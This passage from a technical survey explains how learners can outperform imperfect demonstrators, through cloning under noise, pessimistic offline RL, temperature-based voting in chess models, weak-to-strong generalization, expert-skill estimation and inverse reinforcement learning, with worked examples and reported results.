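where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and the average is over states the learner visits. In a 100-step task, a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last. The learner therefore needs examples from the states it will reach, but it also needs consistent actions in those states, and an expert who acts at random makes the actions harder to learn.

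Belkhale and colleagues tested this by adding noise to scripted experts in two ways. *System noise* disturbs the robot after the expert has chosen an action, so the recording includes the expert's sound response to an unplanned state. *Policy noise* changes the action itself, and the clone learns from the altered action. The researchers matched the two kinds of noise so that the expert visited the same range of states under each.

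In a simple task where a point must move past an obstacle, clones trained on ten recordings with system noise succeeded in 90–100% of low-noise tests, compared with 78–89% for clones trained on recordings with policy noise. When the recordings with policy noise also contained a fixed amount of system noise, the policy noise did little harm and success rose to 95–100%.

Too much variety in the training data also hurts performance. In a harder task, a robot arm had to fit a square nut onto a peg, and the clones trained on 200 recordings. In tests at a noise level of 0.2, clones trained at a noise level of 0.05 succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 82% for those trained at 0.2 and 48% for those trained at 0.4. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.4 to examples spread too thinly.

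Their formula for coverage after a single step shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the expert has left a given state N times, with Gaussian noise of size σ in each of the d dimensions of the next state. The chance that the learner's next state is within ε of a recorded one, even if the learner chooses the same actions as the expert, is

P = 1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N

where erf is the error function from statistics. With ten dimensions, 1,000 examples and σ = ε, the chance is 77%. Doubling the noise brings it down to 0.3%. Belkhale and colleagues conclude that adding data has a much stronger effect than reducing noise, but by their own formula this depends on the dimension. To make up for doubled noise in this example, the learner would need over 500 times as much data with ten dimensions, but only about 2.3 times as much with one.

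Belkhale and colleagues' measurements of human data are less clear. On the nut task, clones trained on a proficient operator succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 36% for those trained on the group rated "better", 12% for "okay" and 2% for "worse". The proficient operator's recordings contained the most varied states, but the worst group's came second, so variety on its own didn't predict success. Action consistency didn't predict success well either, as the worst group had the lowest measured variance. They suspect that their one-step measure doesn't capture differences in strategy, such as which part of the nut an operator grasps. The proficient operator also supplied 200 recordings, against 100 from each group, which may explain part of the higher success rate.

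### What recorded rewards add

*Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) learns from a fixed dataset that includes rewards, without access to the environment. It can use poor actions as evidence of what to avoid, so variation in the data does less harm.

However, choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward is risky. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 990 trials of the reliable action and one trial each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1 and so looks like the best choice.

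Their solution is *pessimism*, which subtracts a penalty from each estimate. The penalty is smaller for actions with more trials. With their formula and a failure probability of one in 1,000, it is about 0.07 for the reliable action and 2.2 for an action with one trial. The reliable action then scores 0.43, and an action that got lucky in its only trial scores −1.2.

The same idea works over many steps:

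1. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, the learner's estimate of its own policy is no higher than the policy's true return.
2. The learner maximises the penalised estimate, so its return is at least the penalised estimate for any target policy.
3. The target's penalised estimate is below its true return by at most twice the total penalty along the target's own path.

Up to a small error from stopping the calculation early, this gives

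J(target) − J(learner) ≤ 2 × expected total penalty along the target's runs

The right-hand side depends on how well the data cover the target, not on how good the data are overall. For N recorded steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order √(SCH⁵/N), where H is the effective horizon under discounting. The target can be any policy with a finite ratio, so with enough data the learner can do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover, which may be better than the expert.

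For the courier's robot, that policy stays on the road and earns 6. If the driver had taken the shortcut in 10% of runs, the robot would also have learned the shortcut's value, and could take it if it was worth 10 or avoid it if it was worth −5.

The best covered policy doesn't have to appear in any single recording. Suppose a round has ten legs, a driver does each leg well half the time, and a bad leg only delays the van. Only one run in 1,024 is good throughout, but each good action appears in half the runs, so the ratio for the policy that does every leg well is 2. Offline RL can put this policy together from pieces of different runs. If a bad leg instead took the van off the route permanently, the last good action would appear in only one run in 1,024, and the ratio would be 1,024.

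These results treat each state separately. In large problems the learner must generalise between states, and coverage may then not be enough. According to Che's summary of the theory, if the data are isolated steps, learning from a manageable amount of data isn't guaranteed even with all-policy coverage and a function class that contains every policy's value function. Those two conditions do guarantee it if the data are whole runs of one policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still assumes coverage, as a bound on the single-policy ratio for the policy that does best after a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

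### Does offline RL outperform cloning in practice?

If an optimal expert produced all the data, rewards don't help in the worst case. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove that the limit Rajaraman and colleagues found for learning from recordings alone then applies to offline RL too. (With returns of at most 1, it becomes SH/N.)

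They also compared cloning on expert data with offline RL on the same amount of data from a noisier expert. The tasks were simulated robot manipulation with scripted experts, and the offline algorithm was conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. These are the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
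|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

On all three tasks, switching to noisier data raised offline RL's success rate by more than switching from cloning to offline RL had. This supports the view that variety becomes useful once rewards are available. However, the comparison is with a clone of the expert, so it doesn't show that offline RL outperformed the expert itself.

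Kumar and colleagues also give a theorem for noisy data, but it bounds the loss by order √H in a setting where no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for long tasks.

Offline RL's advantage on expert data also depended on careful tuning. Without it, offline RL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. When both methods learned from human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks, tuned offline RL scored 78% to cloning's 71% at hammering, 79% to 86% at opening a door, and 74% to 73% at handling a pen. Given the spread between training runs, these results don't clearly favour either method.

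Some of the reported advantage of offline RL may come from comparing it with weak clones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a simulated one-legged robot trained on medium-quality data. An ordinary clone scored 53, while a clone that could represent several ways of acting scored 72, ahead of several offline RL methods. The best offline RL method, which learns a model of the environment, scored 95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline RL study. If a sophisticated method can't outperform cloning, the data may not contain enough information, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

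### When other people can leave the demonstrated path

Other people's actions can take a learner into states the expert never demonstrated, even if the learner copies the expert perfectly. Tang and colleagues study a mediator, such as a routing app, that recommends actions to several drivers and learns from recordings of an earlier app. The *value gap* is the most that any driver loses, compared with the earlier app, when everyone follows the new app's advice. If the two apps produce the same occupancy, the value gap is zero whatever the drivers want.

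Drivers can also ignore the advice. A mediator's *regret* is the most any one driver could gain by deviating while the others obey, and the *regret gap* is the new app's regret minus the old one's. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be of order H even when two mediators have exactly the same occupancy.

Suppose the old app responds to a deviating driver by rerouting the others so that the driver gains nothing by deviating. Nobody deviates in the recordings, so the new app has no example of this response. It may recommend routes that let the deviating driver gain 1 at every later step. Over 100 steps, the driver then gains about 99 by deviating, even though both apps recommend the same routes when everyone follows them.

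With a single agent that can deviate in any way, the regret gap equals the value gap, because the best deviation from either policy is the optimal policy and its return cancels out. With several agents, unlimited recordings don't close the regret gap, and neither does practice in a simulator. A simulator shows what happens after a deviation, but not what the expert would have recommended.

Tang and colleagues give two ways to get that information. Under β-coverage, joint versions of cloning and inverse RL have a regret gap of at most order εμH/β, where 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their first algorithm, MALICE, also assumes β-coverage but removes the factor 1/β by extending ALICE's reweighting to deviations. The second, BLADES, queries the expert for recommendations in the states that deviations lead to, and achieves the same order εμH without β-coverage. Both are idealised,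 and have to consider every allowed deviation by every agent.

β-coverage is an awkward assumption here, because an app that gives drivers no reason to deviate will produce few recordings of deviations. For a mediator that good, asking the expert is probably the more realistic option.

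## Filtering out the expert's mistakes

Without recorded rewards, a learner can still outperform its experts if it can detect a difference between their mistakes and their good actions. For example, mistakes may be rarer, or each expert may make different ones. Plain copying doesn't use this difference and only reproduces the average of the experts, which never outperforms the best of them in the setting that Zhang and colleagues studied.

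### Turning the average into a vote

Copying means choosing each action with the probability the model predicts. *Low-temperature sampling* instead shifts probability towards the more likely actions. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the probability of the most likely action approaches 1.

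The model is an average of the experts, so its most likely action is the one with the most support among them. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, although an action can win with less than half the votes.

Suppose a chess position has one good move, and the experts play it 40% of the time. Whether voting helps depends on what they play the other 60%. The table shows how often the model plays the good move when the errors are spread evenly over six bad moves, at 10% each, and when they all fall on the same bad move.

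| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | Errors all on one move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 (voting) | 100% | 0% |

The spread-out errors could come from careless experts, who each play the good move more often than any other but sometimes pick a bad one at random. Recordings of a single expert would then be enough to find the good move. But the errors could also come from fixed habits, with 40% of the experts always playing the good move and a different 10% always playing each bad one. Most experts would then get this position wrong every time, and finding the good move would require pooling their games.

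Voting also works for specialists. Zhang and colleagues prove that it outperforms every expert if each one plays perfectly in one part of the problem and at random elsewhere. With ten such experts, equally common parts and 20 possible moves, copying plays the good move 14.5% of the time, as often as each expert does across all positions, and each bad move 4.5% of the time. Voting always plays the good move. This assumes unlimited data. With 20 recorded moves from a position, the good move would turn up about three times and could easily lose to a bad one by chance.

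### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on games from the chess site Lichess. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two had caps of 1300 and 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

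At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so they outperformed the best players in their data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The researchers took games played by the 1000-capped model at the lowest temperature and used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that voting mainly removes blunders.

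Zhang and colleagues think the 1500-capped model failed because its data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They measured diversity with entropy, which is high when players choose many different moves in the same position. As they expected, entropy was lower at higher rating caps.

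This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. Disagreement alone also isn't enough for voting to work. If the good move has 10% of the support, one bad move has 20% and seven others have 10% each, the entropy is higher than in either column of the table, but the vote still picks the bad move. Also, two models with caps 300 points apart reached about the same rating, so the limit might come from the models themselves, for instance from their size or from having to play without the board position as input.

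The theory also assumes that every expert could face every input. In real games, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the model cannot take a vote among several experts' moves. It has to pool moves from positions that it represents similarly. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations reflect which side is ahead, which suggests that some pooling is possible.

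These models also differ from the theory in that the majority vote is over characters, not whole moves. Suppose three knight moves have a probability of 15% each and one queen move has 30%. Knight moves begin with N in chess notation, so N is the most likely first character, at 45%. At a low temperature the model then plays a knight move, even though the queen move is twice as likely as any single knight move.

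Lower temperatures also improved ordinary language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test, but that experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. Zhang and colleagues say their results show errors being removed and aren't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

### Experts who write about what they know

The negative result for plain copying assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every input. In practice, lawyers write more about law and doctors more about medicine. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses *skill selection* for a model's benefit from this specialisation, *skill denoising* for the voting effect, and *skill generalisation* for answering questions that none of the experts could answer.

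Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that simply imitates their combined text is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time in both fields, so it outperforms both experts on the test even at temperature 1.

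This is consistent with the rule that an exact copy is only as good as its data. The lawyer's own writing is also 78% correct, because most of it is about law. The copy has an advantage only when the lawyer also has to answer medical questions.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues give a condition that the data must meet. Let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be the experts' expected rewards on an input x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be their shares of the data on that input. The copy's gain over expert a is the average of g(b|x) × (r_b(x) − r_a(x)), and its gain over expert b is the average of g(a|x) × (r_a(x) − r_b(x)). To outperform both experts, the copy needs both gains to be positive, so their sum must be positive too:

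E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

The condition means that each expert should tend to contribute more where they are better. It is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better than the doctor in both fields and wrote most of the text in both, the expression would be positive, but the copy would still be worse than the lawyer because it would mix in some of the doctor's answers.

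Abreu and colleagues tested denoising and selection with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world of some 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Because the facts were invented, a language model could not have learned them in pretraining. In the denoising test, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, the small language model GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts'.

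The number of experts matters a lot here. With 100 experts, about 20 know any given fact, and the wrong answers are scattered. With five experts, the chance that at least two of them know a given fact is only 26%, so the right answer often has no more support than a wrong one.

In the selection setting, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. The model still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

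### Answers that no expert knew

Denoising and selection work only if the data contains the right answer. To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues used questions that combine facts from two experts. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer received, so neither alone could say which award the film's writer received.

The training text contained the single facts, plus up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both parts. The test had about 65,000 two-step questions that crossed from one expert's subject to another's. A one-billion-parameter Llama language model answered 34% of them correctly, while always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so in most cases it had both parts of the answer but failed to combine them.

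Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, and varying the wording of the single facts raised it from 34% to 37%. It rose to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step, the screenwriter's name, before answering. As Abreu and colleagues point out, writing down the step turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

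The training data alone don't determine the answers to these new questions. A model could fit every example by memorising a separate entry for each two-step fact, and it would then have no entry for a new combination. Abreu and colleagues' explanation of why a model might do better relies on a *simplicity bias*, meaning that training favours the simplest function that fits the data. They compare two functions:

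1. Memorising needs one entry for each of the D two-step examples.
2. Chaining looks up the first fact and then uses the result to look up the second. It needs at most one entry for each of the F single facts, plus a fixed cost κ for combining two lookups.

A learner that prefers fewer entries will therefore choose chaining if

D > F + κ

D can exceed F because facts combine. If three facts lead to a screenwriter and four start from that screenwriter, those seven single facts make 12 two-step facts. But the 12 appear in the training data only if the same expert knows all seven. If the experts' subjects are too narrow, the data will contain too few two-step examples to make chaining the simpler option.

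In the largest experiment there were 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, so the condition held unless κ was above 25,500. The model still got about two thirds of the new questions wrong, which suggests that real training follows this kind of simplicity only loosely. The argument also has a gap, because a learner that saw only two-step examples could chain facts correctly within each expert's subject but use a different internal label for the same screenwriter in each one, leaving it unable to connect facts across subjects. The experiment avoids this by also teaching the single facts, which use the same name for the screenwriter throughout.

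Of the three effects, only generalisation applies to inputs that nobody demonstrated, and it depends on an assumption about how the world is structured. It could help the courier's robot combine one driver's route to a bridge with another's route from the bridge to the customer. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

### Learners that don't fit the expert's mistakes

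A learner can also outperform its expert by failing to reproduce the expert's mistakes during training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with pairs of language models. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, so that it played the part of the expert. They then trained a larger model on those labels. To measure success they used the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

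PGR = (strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "strong" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If these scores are 60, 70 and 80, the PGR is 50%. A negative PGR means the large model did worse than the small one.

The strong models outperformed the weak ones in nearly all settings, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest experts and above 40% for some pairs of models of similar size. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the PGR was usually around 10%.

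The strong models copied some of the errors, though larger models copied fewer than smaller ones. When the gap in size was large, accuracy often rose and then fell, even before the model had seen all the training data once. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the widest gap on the language tasks, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

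Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data the strong model would imitate the weak one perfectly, and the gain would disappear. That is right if the strong model is able to represent the weak model's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the case where it isn't, and proved that a gain can then remain even with unlimited data. For predictions of a number, with squared error, they show that

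strong model's true error ≤ weak model's true error − misfit

where the *misfit* is the error that the strong model still makes on the weak model's labels after training. The theorem requires that the set of functions the strong model can learn contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The strong model must also find the best fit in that set.

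Suppose deliveries really take 3 minutes per kilometre. The weak model predicts 3.2 minutes per kilometre, plus 5 minutes for odd house numbers and minus 5 for even ones. The strong model can use only the distance. For deliveries of 10 km, half of them to odd numbers, it learns the weak model's rate but can't learn the house-number error, so it is wrong by 2 minutes and its squared error is 4. The weak model's mean squared error is 29, which is the strong model's 4 plus the misfit of 25 between the two models' predictions.

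The proof is geometric. The strong model's function is the point in its set closest to the weak model's function. Because the set is convex and contains the true function, the lines from that point to the true function and to the weak model's function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

A large misfit shows that two models disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, so that the better one supplied the labels, the misfit matched the loss in accuracy instead of the gain. The same happened when they gave both models little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one.

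On real data about the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit, though not quite as large as the simple theorem requires. For one dataset, Charikar and colleagues list eight strong models, each trained by a different weak model. All eight had a true error above the theorem's limit, which is the weak model's error minus the misfit. For the best of them, the true error was 1.07 and the limit was 0.90. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem with extra error terms for limited data and for a truth that lies slightly outside the strong model's set.

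Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later extended the result to classification, and partly to non-convex sets, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the argument to KL divergence and notes that convexity holds if training changes only the last, linear layer of a network.

The strong model's advantage must come from something other than the labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it comes from pretraining. They repeated the experiment on 471 checkpoints from the pretraining of two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, using models of about 1 billion parameters as the experts. The task was to judge which answers people prefer. With one of the two model families,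 training on the weak labels produced essentially no gain at the first 15 of 154 checkpoints. Accuracy improved at later checkpoints and then levelled off.

In a simplified mathematical model, Yao and colleagues prove that a learner that starts from random settings can fail even with correct labels. Pretraining can bring the learner close enough to the truth to improve on the weak model, up to a limit that depends on the weak model's bias. In simulations, training for too long on the weak model's labels slowly moved the learner back towards the weak model's performance.

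The strong model does better than the model that labelled its examples, but Burns and colleagues note that its pretraining text also includes examples of people doing similar tasks, which are at human level. If those people count as experts too, the strong model may not have outperformed the best expert it learned from.

Recent attempts to increase the gain have had mixed results. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to the training method, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, with GPT-2 as the weak model, the confidence term gave a PGR of 61% on one benchmark's science questions but −11% on another's yes-or-no questions. Adding a classifier that estimates which questions the strong model can answer by itself raised these scores to 65% and 15%.

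### Learning which expert to trust

If the recordings show which expert produced them, the learner can also estimate how good each expert is. Beliaev and colleagues proposed a method for this called ILEED. It assumes that expert i follows the optimal policy π* some of the time and otherwise picks one of the A actions at random:

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / A

Here ρ_i(s) is expert i's skill in state s, between 0 and 1. The method looks for the skills and the single policy π* that together make the recorded actions most likely. It then discards the estimated noise and uses π*. If every skill is set to 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

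In one experiment, each of three simulated experts had mastered one of three tasks. In the other two tasks, the expert acted well only with some fixed probability, and at random otherwise. When that probability was 1%, the learned policy scored 0.70 and the best expert 0.44. At 20%, the policy scored 0.86 and the best expert 0.76, but at 50% the best expert scored higher, with 0.90 compared with 0.86. So the learned policy outperformed the best expert only when the experts had large gaps in their skills that other experts could fill.

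Skill and policy can be hard to separate. If an expert chooses between two actions in a ratio of 70 to 30, that mixture may be optimal. But the first action may also always be right, and the expert may have a skill of 0.4, acting optimally 40% of the time and picking at random otherwise, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it is possible to tell these explanations apart from the data under certain conditions, including knowing how the skills needed in different states are related.

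Another weakness is the assumption that mistakes are random. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead model each expert's data as a mixture of an optimal policy and a worse policy that all the experts share. Their method trains a classifier to predict which expert produced each action, and uses its output to estimate how likely the action is to be optimal. The learner then practises in the environment, using these estimates as rewards.

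On a simulated four-legged robot with experts of widely varying skill, ILEED scored 1,428, about the same as cloning's 1,342. Pan and colleagues' method scored 6,085, compared with an average of 4,016 for the demonstrations. It outperformed the average demonstration in seven of eight tests across four robots and two mixtures of experts. However, these results don't show how much estimating skill helps, because ILEED and cloning, unlike Pan and colleagues' method, couldn't practise.

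The method also needs the experts to differ from one another. When only 5–15% of each expert's actions came from the optimal policy, 43–79% of the actions the method first labelled as optimal were in fact optimal, depending on the robot. Practice in the environment raised this to between 88% and almost 100%.

Even with perfect data, the method can't identify which of the two policies is optimal. Suppose three experts follow the optimal policy 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. The recordings would look the same if the labels "optimal" and "worse" were swapped and the experts followed the optimal policy 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. Pan and colleagues therefore asked an expert to check a few of the labels, and found that one query worked about as well as five. Majority voting and ILEED don't need the query because they rely on assumptions about which behaviour is optimal. Voting treats the most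 common action as the right one, and ILEED attributes to the optimal policy any pattern it can't explain as random noise.

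## Inverse reinforcement learning as a way of matching the expert

Voting and skill estimates improve on the expert by estimating which recorded actions were mistakes. Inverse RL instead infers the expert's reward. The best-known algorithms use that reward to make the learner behave like the expert, and their guarantees are about equalling the expert's performance. A learner could in principle use the inferred reward to find a better policy than the expert's.

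### The case for learning a reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a view they attribute to the whole field of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their example is highway driving. Retracing an expert's path doesn't work, because the traffic is different every time. A driver also trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and much else, and Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write down how much weight to give each one.

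A reward can be much more succinct than a policy. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied taxi routes around Pittsburgh, modelling the roads as more than 300,000 segments. A policy stored as a table would need an entry for every segment, and a new table for every destination. Their reward describes each route with 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, so 22 weights are enough to score every route to every destination. To use these weights, a learner also needs the map and the ability to plan.

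*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists three advantages of inverse reinforcement learning. A small class of rewards narrows down the policies the learner has to consider, the reward may transfer to new problems, and the learner practises in the environment, where it sees the consequences of its own mistakes. Transfer depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about the reward. The other two advantages apply even if the learner stays in the expert's environment.

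### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's return is then w·μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of the policy's feature expectations. (This μ has nothing to do with the recoverability constant.) If the learner's list is within a distance ε of the expert's, then

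|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

because the length of w is at most 1. This holds for every allowed w at once, so the learner doesn't have to know the true weights. It only needs a policy with the right feature expectations, which the algorithm finds as follows:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
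3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The result is a mixture of the policies on the list. The learner draws one at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

For the courier's robot, let the three features be a delivery by the main road, a run that ends in the ditch, and a delivery by the shortcut. The driver's feature expectations are (0.9, 0.1, 0). Suppose the first policy always takes the shortcut, which gives (0, 0, 1). The weights that most favour the driver over this policy are proportional to (0.9, 0.1, −1), and the best policy for them always stays on the main road. The mixture of these two policies that comes closest to the driver's feature expectations uses the main road 95% of the time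 and the shortcut 5% of the time. Subtracting the mixture's expectations from the driver's gives (−0.05, 0.1, −0.05), so the next weights reward the ditch and penalise both kinds of delivery. The best policy for those weights drives into the ditch every time. With this policy added, a mixture of 90% main road and 10% ditch matches the driver's feature expectations exactly, and the robot earns 5.4.

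The algorithm rewarded the ditch because the robot wasn't ending up there often enough. The guarantee is two-sided: a learner within ε of the expert can be at most ε worse and at most ε better, so a poor expert yields a poor learner. (Syed and Schapire's 2007 version, in which the learner knows the sign of each weight, guards only against doing worse.)

The example also shows that the algorithm need not recover the true reward, as Abbeel and Ng point out. They tested it in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. For a careful style, the figures were zero and 0.01%. When the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight.

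Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a person could pick an acceptable policy from the list, which is how they chose the policies in the simulator. In the courier example, the list includes the policy that stays on the road and the one that takes the shortcut. Someone who knew what deliveries were worth could therefore pick a policy that outperforms the driver, but the improvement would come from that person's knowledge of the reward.

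To get within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recorded runs, where γ is the discount factor. The number of states doesn't appear. With ten features, an error of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 12,000 runs, whether there are a hundred states or a billion.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. On a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the performance of an optimal expert, while methods that copied actions needed many more. This test suited inverse RL because the learner had an exact model of the grid and the true reward was a weighted sum of the features.

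Leaving out a feature that matters can greatly reduce the learner's reward. Suppose the only features are "delivered" and "in the ditch". The robot can then match the driver by delivering over the shortcut in 90% of runs and driving into the ditch in the rest. On average, it earns 9 if the shortcut is worth 10, and −4.5 if the shortcut crosses the customer's garden and is worth −5. Matching features, unlike matching occupancy, doesn't keep a learner on the demonstrated roads. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows for missing features by adding a loss proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss in any one state.

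### Maximum entropy and adversarial training

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match the expert's features, so that it expresses no preference beyond what the matching requires. If every action has a certain outcome, this gives

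P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

where f(path) lists the path's feature totals and θ the weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner finds θ by maximising the likelihood of the recorded paths. The gradient is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so fitting stops when the two are equal. The learner then gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the true reward weights are.

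If the courier's robot has a separate feature for each of its three routes, the fit must make a main-road delivery nine times as likely as the ditch. The fitted rewards for these two outcomes therefore differ by log 9, about 2.2, while the true rewards differ by 6. Because no recorded run uses the shortcut, the fit lowers the shortcut's reward without limit, whether its true reward is 10 or −5.

Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on about 1,850 taxi trips and tested it on 7,403 others. Its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier form of inverse RL. The test measured how well the model predicted the drivers' routes, so it would have counted a better route than the driver's as an error.

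Ho and Ermon showed that methods of this kind share one structure, a game between two players:

min over π, max over r in R, of J(expert; r) − J(π; r)

Inverse reinforcement learning can be described as a game between two players. One player chooses a reward from a class R to maximise the gap between the expert's expected return and the learner's, and the learner then improves its policy under that reward. If R contains all weighted sums of the features whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1, the largest gap equals the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, and the game is the one in Abbeel and Ng's method. Adding an entropy bonus for the learner gives maximum-entropy inverse RL.

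*Generative adversarial imitation*, Ho and Ermon's own method, replaces the fixed features with a neural network that learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The learner gets more reward for pairs that the network classifies as the expert's. If the network classifies as well as possible, the learner in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are identical. Ho and Ermon also prove that if R contains every possible reward, inverse RL followed by reinforcement learning returns exactly the expert's occupancy. In the proof, rewards rise for whatever the learner does less often than the expert and fall for whatever it does more often, which is also how the ditch got its positive weight.

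The game also shows why the match is usually two-sided. Suppose R contains −r whenever it contains r. A learner that beats the expert by 2 under r then trails by 2 under −r, which is an error of 2 in the game. To aim to outperform the expert, the learner would need some reason to rule out −r.

Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the physically complex tasks, it got at least 70% of the way from random behaviour to the expert's performance, almost regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert, while cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a task where an arm reaches for a target. Two methods with fixed linear features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, which illustrates the risk of using too narrow a reward class.

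### Inverse RL as maximum likelihood

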